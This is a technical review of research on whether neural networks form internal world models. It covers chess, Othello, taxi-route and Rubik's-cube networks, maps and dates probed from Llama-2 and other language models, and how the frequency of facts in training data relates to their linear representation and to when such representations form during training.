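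Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network keeps the board separate from the information it uses to choose moves, so it can get better at predicting the board without choosing better moves. This is less likely with next-state prediction, which applies to all the activations that produce the next token. But the cube networks that learned colours and moves together also predicted the state from their final layer, as the chess networks did, and they improved a lot. The position of the extra task in the network therefore can't explain the difference by itself.

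How the networks have to use the state may matter more. Every turn of a Rubik's cube is legal, and the best one can depend on the whole cube, so an error in the state is likely to lead to a bad move. Whether a chess move is legal usually depends on only part of the board, and a network that represents the board correctly can still misapply the rules.

The chess test may also obscure improvements, since one illegal move in a game counts as a failure. If a network's chance of an illegal move falls from 10% to 5% per turn, its failure rate over 60 turns falls only from 99.8% to 95.4%, whereas the cube score rises with every additional cube solved. This difference in scoring can't be the full explanation either, because the board task made only a small difference to the Lichess network in familiar openings, where its failure rate was low enough for an improvement to show.

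## Do larger models hold more accurate world representations?

Larger models usually hold more accurate world representations when the training data stay the same, but the gains shrink once a model is big enough to represent its world. In Othello, four layers seem to be enough. Language models' representations of real places keep improving up to the largest sizes tested, though unevenly, and some of the measured gain may come from the probes rather than the models.

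### How many layers does Othello need?

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks on more than 20 million random games. The networks had one to eight layers, with either one or eight attention heads (the parts of a layer that use information from earlier moves) per layer. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, while the larger networks did so more than 99% of the time.

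The researchers then probed each layer with the "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels. In the eight-layer network, the probe's accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth, where it levelled off. Accuracy after the first layer was about the same in networks with one, four or eight layers. So the small networks compute the board as well as the larger ones at a given depth, but have too few layers to finish it.

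Each layer processes all the moves at once, using only the results of earlier layers, so a long chain of flips, each depending on earlier ones, is easier to compute with several layers. An accuracy of about 91% is still well above the 81% that Garg's baseline reached without computing any flips, and covers roughly half the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

Hazineh and colleagues also tested whether the networks use their internal representation of the board. They took two possible next moves in a game, gave the network one of them, and edited its activations to match the board that the other would have produced. If the edit works, the network's predictions should resemble the ones it makes after the other move. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two. A network with four layers, one head and about half as many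 weights gave similar results. In one-layer networks, the edits had no effect.

Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it, which may be right, but their test can't establish it. They could edit a one-layer network only after its single layer, and edits after the last layer also fail in deeper networks that do use the board. A one-layer network might compute part of the board and use it within that layer, before the edit takes place.

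### Doubling the depth in chess

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* makes a more controlled comparison, between an 8-layer network with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer network with 50 million. Both networks trained on the same human games for the same number of passes. Both also have 512 activations per token, so their probes have the same number of inputs.

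| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares read correctly by a probe | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same for an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Legal moves on the altered board after an edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Player skill classified correctly by a probe | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Games won against the weakest level of Stockfish | 49.6% | 69.6% |

The deeper network represents the board more accurately, but the smaller one was already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. On an average board, the probe misreads about 0.6 squares in the smaller network and 0.3 in the deeper one. The difference in playing strength is much bigger, so the extra layers probably helped mostly with choosing better moves.

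The 8-layer network represented the board most accurately at layer 6, while the 16-layer network didn't reach a similar accuracy until layer 12. The deeper network might have been expected to work out the board by layer 6 too, then use its remaining layers to choose a move. It may not have done so because training only rewards the final prediction, so a network gains nothing by working out the board early. With only one network of each size, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

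### A smaller taxi network that makes fewer mistakes

The taxi networks seem to show the opposite. *World Modeling in Transformers* compares two networks trained on random walks through Manhattan. Both have 48 layers, but one has about four times as many activations per token as the other.

| | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Activations per token | 1,600 | 384 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | about 90 million |
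| Tokens seen in training, with repeats | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Intersections where most position edits work | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly by probes | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Moves after which a wrong intersection scores highest | 1.52% | 0.56% |
| Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Routes completed despite detours | 63.1% | 77.5% |

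The narrow network locates the taxi about as well as the wide network in ordinary driving, but on difficult routes it loses track of the taxi's position about a third as often. It also recovers within five moves 91.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the wide network.

The researchers note that longer training may partly explain the narrow network's better results. It went through the training data six times and the wide network only once, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller network is better. The narrow network is so much smaller that its training still took only about a third as much computation.

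The researchers also trained a new copy of the narrow network and measured it at several checkpoints, which allows a rough comparison at equal training. Each update used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, so the copy would have been trained on 4.7 billion tokens after about 72,000 updates. The nearest checkpoints are at 45,000 and 110,000 updates. Between these two checkpoints, the share of intersections decoded reliably rose from 97.6% to 99.1%, the share of intersections where most position edits worked rose from 66.7% to 77.9%, and the accuracy of the street probes rose from 74.9% to 79.3%.

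The wide network did better on all three measures after training on the same number of tokens. The two training runs differed in other ways, such as the number of sequences per update, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that a larger network learns a usable map from less training, and that a smaller one can catch up on some measures by training for longer.

### How large does a network have to be to track a chess game?

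All the networks discussed so far were trained to predict moves, so any world representation they formed was a by-product. Walker and Lyons instead trained networks to output the correct chess position after every move. Their results therefore show what a network of a given size can learn to compute when the position is its training target, but not whether a representation of the position would emerge from next-token prediction.

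Every network was trained on the same 10 million human games. The table gives results for a transformer and for Mamba-3, a recurrent network that updates a running summary of the game with each move. A position counts as correct only if all 75 parts of the game state are right, including castling rights and the move counters.

| | Parameters | Human games | Random games cut to the same lengths | Full random games |
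|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.1 million | 26.69% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| Transformer | 7.8 million | 74.44% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| Transformer | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| Transformer | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| Mamba-3 | 3.3 million | 51.97% | 26.5% | 5.7% |
| Mamba-3 | 8.7 million | 98.13% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Mamba-3 | 21.0 million | 99.94% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 43.3 million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |

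Increasing the transformer's size beyond about 18 million parameters still helps on random games but adds almost nothing on human games, so testing only on human games would hide the benefit. Doubling the transformer from 18 to 37 million parameters adds only 0.1 percentage points on human games, but about 5 points on random games of the same length and more than 13 on full random games, which average 328 moves instead of 69.

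The type of network can matter as much as its size. Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, tracked 99.1% of positions in human games at about 8 million parameters, while the transformer tracked 74.4%. A recurrent network can update the position one move at a time, which suits this task, while a transformer has to work it out from the whole list of moves in a fixed number of layers. The larger transformers had both more layers and more activations, so the results can't show which of the two they needed.

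The ranking also depends on the test. The largest Gated DeltaNet came second of the four designs on the shortened random games (98.7%) but last on the full ones (61.2%). Much of this drop was due to counting. In the full games, the model got every square right in 87.4% of positions but both move counters right in only 65.9%.

These results also help to interpret the board representations that emerge in chess networks. On human games, the transformer with 18 million parameters got more than 99.99% of the individual parts of the state right. A probe on the 25-million-parameter network that learned only to predict the next character got 99.1% of squares right. The notation and the tests differ, but a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the larger network's errors. It also had to learn to imitate human players, and training on next-token prediction does little to correct errors in parts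 of the board that rarely affect the next move.

The model size needed depends on the world being modelled. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based environments. Models with 1.5 billion parameters already captured most of the dynamics in structured environments, such as simulated households, but larger models kept doing better in more open-ended ones. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Atari games, using a fixed dataset for each game. The best size varied from game to game when a separate model learned each one. When one model learned all 26, increasing its size beyond what was needed to fit the training data improved results on every game. In both experiments, as in the chess benchmark, models were trained directly on the behaviour of the world.

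### Maps inside Llama-2

The real world is far larger than any board or synthetic city, so it should take more capacity to represent. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of real locations in Llama-2, Meta's family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models three sets of place names, with about 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. They saved the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude from these activations.

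Let A be a table of activations with one row per place, and Y a table of the true coordinates. The probe's weights are

Ŵ = argmin over W of [ ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ] = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term measures how far the predicted coordinates, AW, are from the true ones. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose λ using the training places and then calculated R² on places outside the training set.

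They did the same for dates, using the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. The table shows R² for activations taken 60% of the way through each model. The 7B model's probe leaves some of the variation unexplained, and the last column shows how much of that the 70B model's probe explains.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B | Share of the remaining error removed from 7B to 70B |
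|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

R² rose with model size on all six datasets. Replacing the linear probe with a two-layer one made little difference, so the larger models' higher scores can't be explained only by their storing the same information in a more linear form.

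The figures don't clearly show that the largest model has a special advantage with local detail, though Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The score rose by 0.14 for New York and only 0.03 for the world, but the world score started at 0.881, so it couldn't have risen by 0.14. The 70B model cut the remaining error by 25% for the world and 18% for New York, where its probe still misses almost two thirds of the variation.

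### Size or training data?

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, a family of research models, at six sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy again rose with size, but the Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. The researchers suspect this is because Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

Size can't explain that gap, because the largest Pythia model tested is about as big as the smallest Llama-2. Those two models also have the same number of activations per token, 4,096, so their probes have the same number of inputs. But besides the number of training tokens, the two families differ in the text they were trained on, and Llama-2 has a newer design. A fair test of whether the number of tokens explains the gap would be to train the same model on 300 billion and on 2 trillion tokens from the same source.

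All eight Pythia models used in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (2023) learned from the same batches of text in the same order. Their improvement with size is therefore good evidence that size helps when the data are fixed.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the test to many more model families, including GPT-2, OPT and BERT. They used nearly the same list of places and asked each model "Where is X in the world?" before probing it. Even tiny models had a rough map, and within families the map generally became more accurate with size. This pattern was less regular across families. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size. Multilingual models tended to do worse than others of their size, even though their training text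 probably covered more of the world.

### Do larger models just give the probe more inputs?

Larger models usually have more activations per token. A linear probe receives 4,096 inputs from Llama-2 7B and 8,192 from Llama-2 70B. Even random features can help a linear probe, so probes could score higher on the larger model even if it doesn't represent the world more accurately.

Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each model's activations to a copy of themselves. This doubled the number of inputs without adding information, and the probes did slightly worse. But the control is too weak. If *x* is the list of activations, a linear probe on two copies computes

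W₁x + W₂x = (W₁ + W₂)x

A linear probe on copied activations is still a linear probe on *x*, because the copies give it no new combinations to use. An untrained network of the same width would be a better baseline because, like a trained network, it provides more distinct features as it gets wider.

That baseline has changed the conclusion in another field. Researchers sometimes use language models' activations to predict how long people take to read a word or how their brains respond to it, and larger models appear to do better. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) used untrained Pythia models to correct for the number of activations, and the advantage reversed. The same correction might have a much smaller effect on predictions of coordinates, but the result shows that the number of activations can seriously distort comparisons between model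 sizes.

Some evidence suggests that having more activations to probe doesn't give larger models a serious advantage on maps. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed models that process images and found that about 40% of the activations were enough for nearly the best R². In two models from the Qwen family, the top 10% gave 90% of the best score. These activations were chosen by their weights in a probe trained on all of them, so a probe limited to a random 10% would probably do worse. Still, if most of a model's activations add little, doubling their number is unlikely to account for a large gain.

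Older results also show that predicting locations doesn't require a long list of activations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, using linear probes for the coordinates of about 3,500 cities. Compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates, the error was 55.5% lower for the larger BERT and 45.4% lower for the smaller one. For RoBERTa, the reductions were 46.6% and 39.8%. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, had a reduction of 49.8%, more than every model except the larger BERT. But it was trained on 150 billion words of news, compared with about 3 billion words for BERT.

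A simple method with much more text can match a larger network with less text. The average errors were still between about 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, often small enough to identify the continent but not the country.

### Why does even a small model have a map?

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for both the maps in tiny models and the success of Word2Vec. It proves, for simple word vectors, that a map-like arrangement forms when the distance between two places mainly determines how often their names appear together. A model that learns which names tend to appear together will therefore pick up a rough map, even if it has little capacity for anything else. The paper's predictions also held in larger models.

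*World Properties without World Models* (2026) recovered the coordinates of places from fixed word vectors, with scores of 0.48 to 0.66 depending on the vectors and the test. These scores are a stricter baseline for Llama-2 than random guessing. If they are comparable with Llama-2's scores on world places, 0.881 for the 7B model and 0.911 for the 70B model, simple associations between words could account for more than half of what the probes find. Most of what Llama-2 adds is already present in the 7B model, and the 70B model scores only 0.03 higher.

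### Do larger models have a better map or know more countries?

A probe can also score well when the model contains no map. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country, so that one direction in its activations means "in France" and another means "in Spain". A probe could place every town at the centre of its country by using the latitude and longitude of that centre as the weights on the country's feature. R² would be high, but the probe would have learned the countries' positions from its training examples.

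To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country's places left out, then tested them on those places. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.5 for a random one.

| Average error | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries included in the probe's training | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
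| Countries left out | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| US states left out | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| New York boroughs left out | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |

Leaving a country out more than doubled the error, but the predictions were still much better than chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the models represent space in their own coordinates, and that the probe has to memorise how these correspond to latitude and longitude. A hierarchy of features, such as "in Europe" or "in the Balkans", could produce the same pattern.

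The probe's error for countries left out of its training data hardly changed with model size, even from 7B to 70B parameters. So the rise in R² over that range may reflect better knowledge of individual places rather than a more accurate arrangement of countries. In New York, the predictions for left-out boroughs were close to random at every size, although the 70B model did slightly better.

The first row is also surprising, because the error didn't fall even for countries that the probe had seen, while R² rose from 0.881 to 0.911. The two scores measure different things and weight the places differently. R² counts every place equally, so countries with many places in the dataset dominate it. The error in the table is an average over countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one. The list of places comes from English Wikipedia, so it contains many more from English-speaking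 countries. The larger models may have improved mostly on places in countries that were already well covered.

Godey and colleagues found some evidence that larger models hold more accurate world representations. As the Pythia models grew, the probe's error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not narrow significantly. The error also became more unequal between countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the error is the same in every country and higher when a few countries account for most of it.

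Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased, but the Gini coefficient depends on relative differences. If the errors for two countries fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 3, both improve by the same amount, yet the coefficient rises by half. The inequality persists in larger models, but people in poorly represented countries aren't necessarily worse off with them. Larger models usually represent those countries more accurately too, though still less accurately than well-represented ones.

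### Newer models and what they can answer

Recent comparisons mostly test models' answers rather than probing their activations. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can link GPS coordinates to places. The table shows the accuracy of several models from 2025, with smaller models first in each family.

| | City | Province | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1.3% | 32.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.5% | 44.4% | 77.1% |
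| GPT-5.1 | 12.9% | 61.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.8% | 35.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.6% | 42.9% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-Large | 10.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |

Larger models did better at every level within each family, but even they rarely named the right city. Size doesn't reliably predict accuracy across families. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model identified countries about as well as a Qwen model nearly ten times its size. The companies may have trained the models in a family on different data, so these results can't isolate the effect of size as results from the Pythia models can.

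In another test, a much larger model was not clearly better. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) tested Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on recalling the coordinates of places from memory. Their average errors were 215 and 217 kilometres respectively. When the models had to draw a box around each place instead, the larger model's boxes overlapped more with the correct areas (a score of 0.195 compared with 0.137), but were farther from the right location on average (264 kilometres compared with 222).

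Very small models may not answer from a map at all. For *how does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger called henry asked language models whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water, then mapped how confident they were (described in Willison, 2025). A Qwen 2.5 model with 500 million parameters classified the whole planet as land. The outlines of something like continents began to appear in the map from a model three times larger.

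Probes find a rough map in models smaller than that, but this doesn't necessarily mean the smallest Qwen model has a map it can't use. The probes use place names, while the land-or-water test uses coordinates written as numbers. A model could represent roughly where Paris is without being able to work out what lies at 49° north and 2° east.

The same problem makes it hard to judge how well newer models know individual cities. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Before any extra training, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-9B scored worse than descriptions picked at random from the same city, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly better. (The descriptions came from Airbnb listings, so a model could also lose points for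 writing in a different style.)

These models are all of moderate size, so the results don't rule out that a sufficiently large model could form a detailed map of a city. But the models are two to three years newer than Llama-2, and they still seem to contain little information about where things are within two of the most written-about cities in the world.

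## How often must a fact appear in web text before it is represented linearly?

In the three language models where researchers have counted this, facts of a given kind reliably had a linear representation once each had appeared about one to four thousand times on average. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) obtained these numbers mainly from the OLMo models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Because OLMo's developers publish the training text and many checkpoints, the researchers could compare training data, model size and training time in a single experiment, which is rare for models trained on web text.

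### From "France" to "Paris"

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure of linearity in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They describe a fact as a subject (France), a relation (capital city) and an object (Paris). A model completes "The capital of France is" by passing its activations through many nonlinear layers. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a single matrix and a fixed offset could replace that computation.

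Let *s* be the activations at the word "France" in an earlier layer, and *o* the activations in the last layer, from which the model predicts "Paris". The model computes *o* = F(*s*), where F stands for everything that happens in between. Close to one particular subject *s*₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

The matrix W, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. It works like a tangent to a curve, which is accurate near the point where it touches, but farther away only if the curve is almost straight. If a formula derived from France also turns "Japan" into "Tokyo", the model's computation must be close to linear for this relation.

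To avoid relying on one country, the researchers average W and b over eight examples. The averaged matrix tends to understate how much *o* changes, so they multiply it by a number β, usually greater than 1. The result is a linear relational embedding, or LRE:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Unlike a probe, which is trained to produce the right answers, an LRE comes from the model's own computation, apart from a few settings such as β and the choice of layer.

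Hernandez and colleagues used two scores to judge an LRE. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same next token. Causality is the share of interventions that succeed. To make the model name Tokyo as the capital of France, for example, they run the LRE backwards to find the necessary change in the activations for "France":

Δs = W⁻¹(o_Tokyo − o_Paris)

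They add Δs to the activations and check whether "Tokyo" becomes the model's top prediction. (In practice, they use an approximate inverse of W, because the exact one can be dominated by unimportant directions.)

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations tested. For others, such as company CEOs, no LRE worked well, even on facts the model recalled correctly.

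### Counting joint mentions

Merullo and colleagues investigated whether frequency explains why some relations are linear and others aren't. They took 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects, and searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for sequences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. They searched the text in the order the models had been trained on it, so they knew how many joint mentions had occurred in the training text by each checkpoint.

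"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" fitted linear relational embeddings (LREs) at eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, taken between 41 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. For GPT-J, the paper had only the finished model, and it counted how often a fact's subject and object appeared in the same document.

A text that mentions both entities in a fact may not state the fact, since an article that contains "France" and "Paris" may be about a football match. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) examined documents matched by joint mention and found that only a fraction would help answer the question, although most were broadly relevant.

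Merullo and colleagues mostly relied on causality, because faithfulness can be misleading early in training. If a model predicts "the" after every prompt, an LRE that always outputs "the" is perfectly faithful but contains no facts.

### The threshold

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with joint mentions of the subject and object, 0.66 with mentions of the subject alone, and 0.59 with mentions of the object alone. How often the two appear together therefore seems to matter most.

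Merullo and colleagues treat a relation as nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. The table shows the number of joint mentions per fact above which relations reached this level on average.

| | Parameters | Joint mentions per fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The smaller OLMo model needed 2.2 times as many mentions as OLMo-7B to represent a fact linearly. But GPT-J, which is slightly smaller than OLMo-7B and trained on different text, needed only about half as many mentions as OLMo-7B, so size can't be the only factor. The counting method doesn't explain this gap, because GPT-J's mentions were counted over whole documents, which gives slightly higher totals and would raise its threshold.

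*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also suggests that larger models need fewer mentions of a fact. It reports a power law between a model's size and how often a fact must appear before the model learns it, for both invented biographies and Wikipedia facts. However, this threshold is for learning a fact, not for representing it linearly.

### A common relation and a rare one

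Suppose each fact of one kind has 100,000 joint mentions in the full 2 trillion tokens, and each fact of another kind has 3,000. If the mentions are spread evenly through the text, a model will have seen the following number of mentions per fact by each checkpoint.

| Tokens seen | Common relation | Rare relation |
|---|---|---|
| 41 billion | 2,050 | 62 |
| 104 billion | 5,200 | 156 |
| 209 billion | 10,450 | 314 |
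| 419 billion | 20,950 | 629 |
| 628 billion | 31,400 | 942 |
| 838 billion | 41,900 | 1,257 |
| 1 trillion | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 trillion | 100,000 | 3,000 |

In OLMo-7B, the common relation is already above the threshold of 1,998 at the earliest checkpoint, while the rare relation passes it only between the last two checkpoints. The threshold in OLMo-1B is 4,447. The common relation is above it by the time the model has trained on 104 billion tokens, and the rare relation never passes it.

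Comparing a rare relation with a common one separates the effect of training time from that of exposure. The rare relation reaches 1,998 mentions after about 1.3 trillion tokens, by which point OLMo-7B has trained over 30 times as long as it had when the common relation reached that count. Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold had very high causality at every checkpoint. An earlier abstract of the work, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, concludes that linear representations result from repeated mentions, not from long training.

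The experiment could have missed some effects of training time. OLMo-7B had already trained for 10,000 steps by 41 billion tokens, so the results don't cover the very beginning of training. Causality also can't rise much once it is close to 1, which could hide an advantage of longer training.

A model can also recall facts accurately without representing them linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 190 trillion tokens of similar text. Conversely, at one point in training, causality for the relation between foods and their countries was 65%, while the model got only 42% of the answers right. In the finished model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points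 or less on average.

### What the average hides

The thresholds apply to the average number of joint mentions across the facts in a relation. If nine facts have 100 joint mentions each and a tenth has 19,100, the average is 2,000, even though most of the facts are rare. So we can't infer from the thresholds how many mentions a particular fact needs.

Merullo and colleagues' attempt to estimate frequency from linearity had a similar limit. They fitted a regression on OLMo that used LRE scores and the model's confidence to estimate how often an object appears in the training text. On GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% without the LRE scores and 31% for guessing the average. For example, it estimated 57,867 mentions of Brown University when the true number was 80,660. Overall, though, its estimates of joint mentions were barely better than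 guessing the average.

Some evidence suggests that frequency also matters for individual facts within a relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer model OLMo 3 7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named every capital correctly. An LRE gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that the paper added, which are rarer in text. Its errors included naming Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast. With so few countries, this is only suggestive.

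### Does frequency still predict linearity in newer models?

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link between frequency and faithfulness than the original experiment did. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with joint mentions of the subject and object, 0.57 with mentions of the object alone, and 0.14 with mentions of the subject alone.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents, correlated ranks and tested some different relations. They also looked only at a finished model. If most of its relations had already passed the threshold, other factors would account for more of the remaining differences.

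Faithfulness also has problems, because researchers usually score only the first token of an answer. When asked where 91 people had studied, OLMo 3 began 54 answers with "University", and an LRE that predicts "University" counts as correct for all 54. For two relations about the years in which US presidents were born or elected, faithfulness was initially 1.0 because the model and the LRE were both predicting a space. After the researchers fixed this, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79.

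They also found a better predictor of faithfulness than joint mentions. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used Jacobians averaged over other countries to read out what the model was ready to output about France. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as the name of the capital. Although the readout uses no information about the question, its score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo 3 and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models.

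Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear mainly when the subject readily evokes the answer. Frequency could be one reason, since text that often mentions France and Paris together gives a model many chances to link them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theory consistent with this, worked out for a one-layer model. The activations for "France" would contain a sum of patterns for Paris, the euro, Europe and so on, and a later step would select the one that answers the prompt. A strong pattern for Paris would be easy to read with an LRE.

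The measurement method can also affect which relations look linear. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Jacobian with a trained probe and found that linearity varied between models, between layers and with the wording of the question. A threshold measured with one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

Linearity seems to matter in practice because it predicts which facts a model can use to generalize from fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each answer in a relation an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned models on examples such as Paris → crab, without explaining the rule, and tested whether the models also answered "crab" for Munich. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success on this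 test correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the frequency of the subjects, the model's recall of the original facts, and the numbers of subjects and answers. They didn't control for how often each subject and its answer appear together, so frequency could still explain part of the correlation.

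### Adding and removing mentions

These results are all correlations, and common relations differ from rare ones in ways besides frequency. For instance, a country has one well-known capital, while a company's chief executive changes every few years. To find out whether joint mentions cause linear representations, researchers would have to change the training text.

To study factual knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a short stretch of training from early checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, after replacing some of the documents. When they removed the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of the targeted facts, the models learned fewer of those facts, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the learning completely,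 but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the text. When they instead moved the documents that mentioned both to an earlier point in training, the models learned more of the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

So joint mentions help a model learn a fact, but they aren't the only source. The models had also seen mentions in earlier text, and could have pieced some facts together from documents that mention only the subject or only the object. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the models' answers, not whether the models represented the facts linearly. Fitting LREs to their altered checkpoints would test the threshold directly.

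Studies of recall also give some reason to think that the timing of mentions matters. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, the model forgot roughly 5% of facts with over 1,000 joint mentions and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. Among facts with similar frequencies, it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with invented facts, in which each mention slightly strengthened a model's memory, but the effect faded unless the fact came up again. Two thousand mentions early in training, followed by none, might therefore leave a weaker representation than the same number spread evenly. The OLMo results can't show this, because most facts presumably recur throughout the text.

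It is also unclear whether a similar threshold applies to a world state that changes. Capitals, like the place coordinates in Llama-2, are stored facts that stay the same, so a model can learn each one by repetition. A chess network has to work out a new board after every move, and most of the boards it represents correctly never appeared in its training data.

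## When in training do world representations form, and in what order?

World representations usually form early in training, start out coarse and keep improving long afterwards. In the small networks that researchers have followed closely, a rough version appeared within the first fifth of training. The finer details of the order are less certain because several come from a single training run. Hardly anyone has measured when models trained on web text form a representation of a world state.

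### How a checkpoint study works

Researchers run the same inputs through each of a network's checkpoints, then train and test a new probe on the activations from each one. They plot the probe's score next to the training loss and a measure of behaviour to see when each improved. A checkpoint from before training provides the untrained baseline.

Each checkpoint needs its own probe because a network can change where it stores information. Suppose a network stores latitude in its first activation early in training and in its second activation later. A probe trained on the later version uses only the second activation, so it would fail to detect latitude in the earlier version. The probe's score would then rise during training even if the map did not improve. Similarly, the two Othello notations described earlier had matching board representations in different orientations. Yang and Park avoid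 the problem even in their illustrations by finding the coordinate directions again for each checkpoint and drawing the map in the plane that fits them best.

An old probe can still answer a different question, namely whether the network has kept the same format.

New probes don't solve every problem. Researchers often choose which layer to probe by looking at the finished network, and an earlier checkpoint may hold the information in another layer. The score itself can also hide progress. The typical error of a probe with a given R² is

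typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation

If the longitudes of a set of cities have a standard deviation of 70°, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of 7°, and an R² of 0.999 means 2.2°. On a graph of R², either value would make the map look fully formed.

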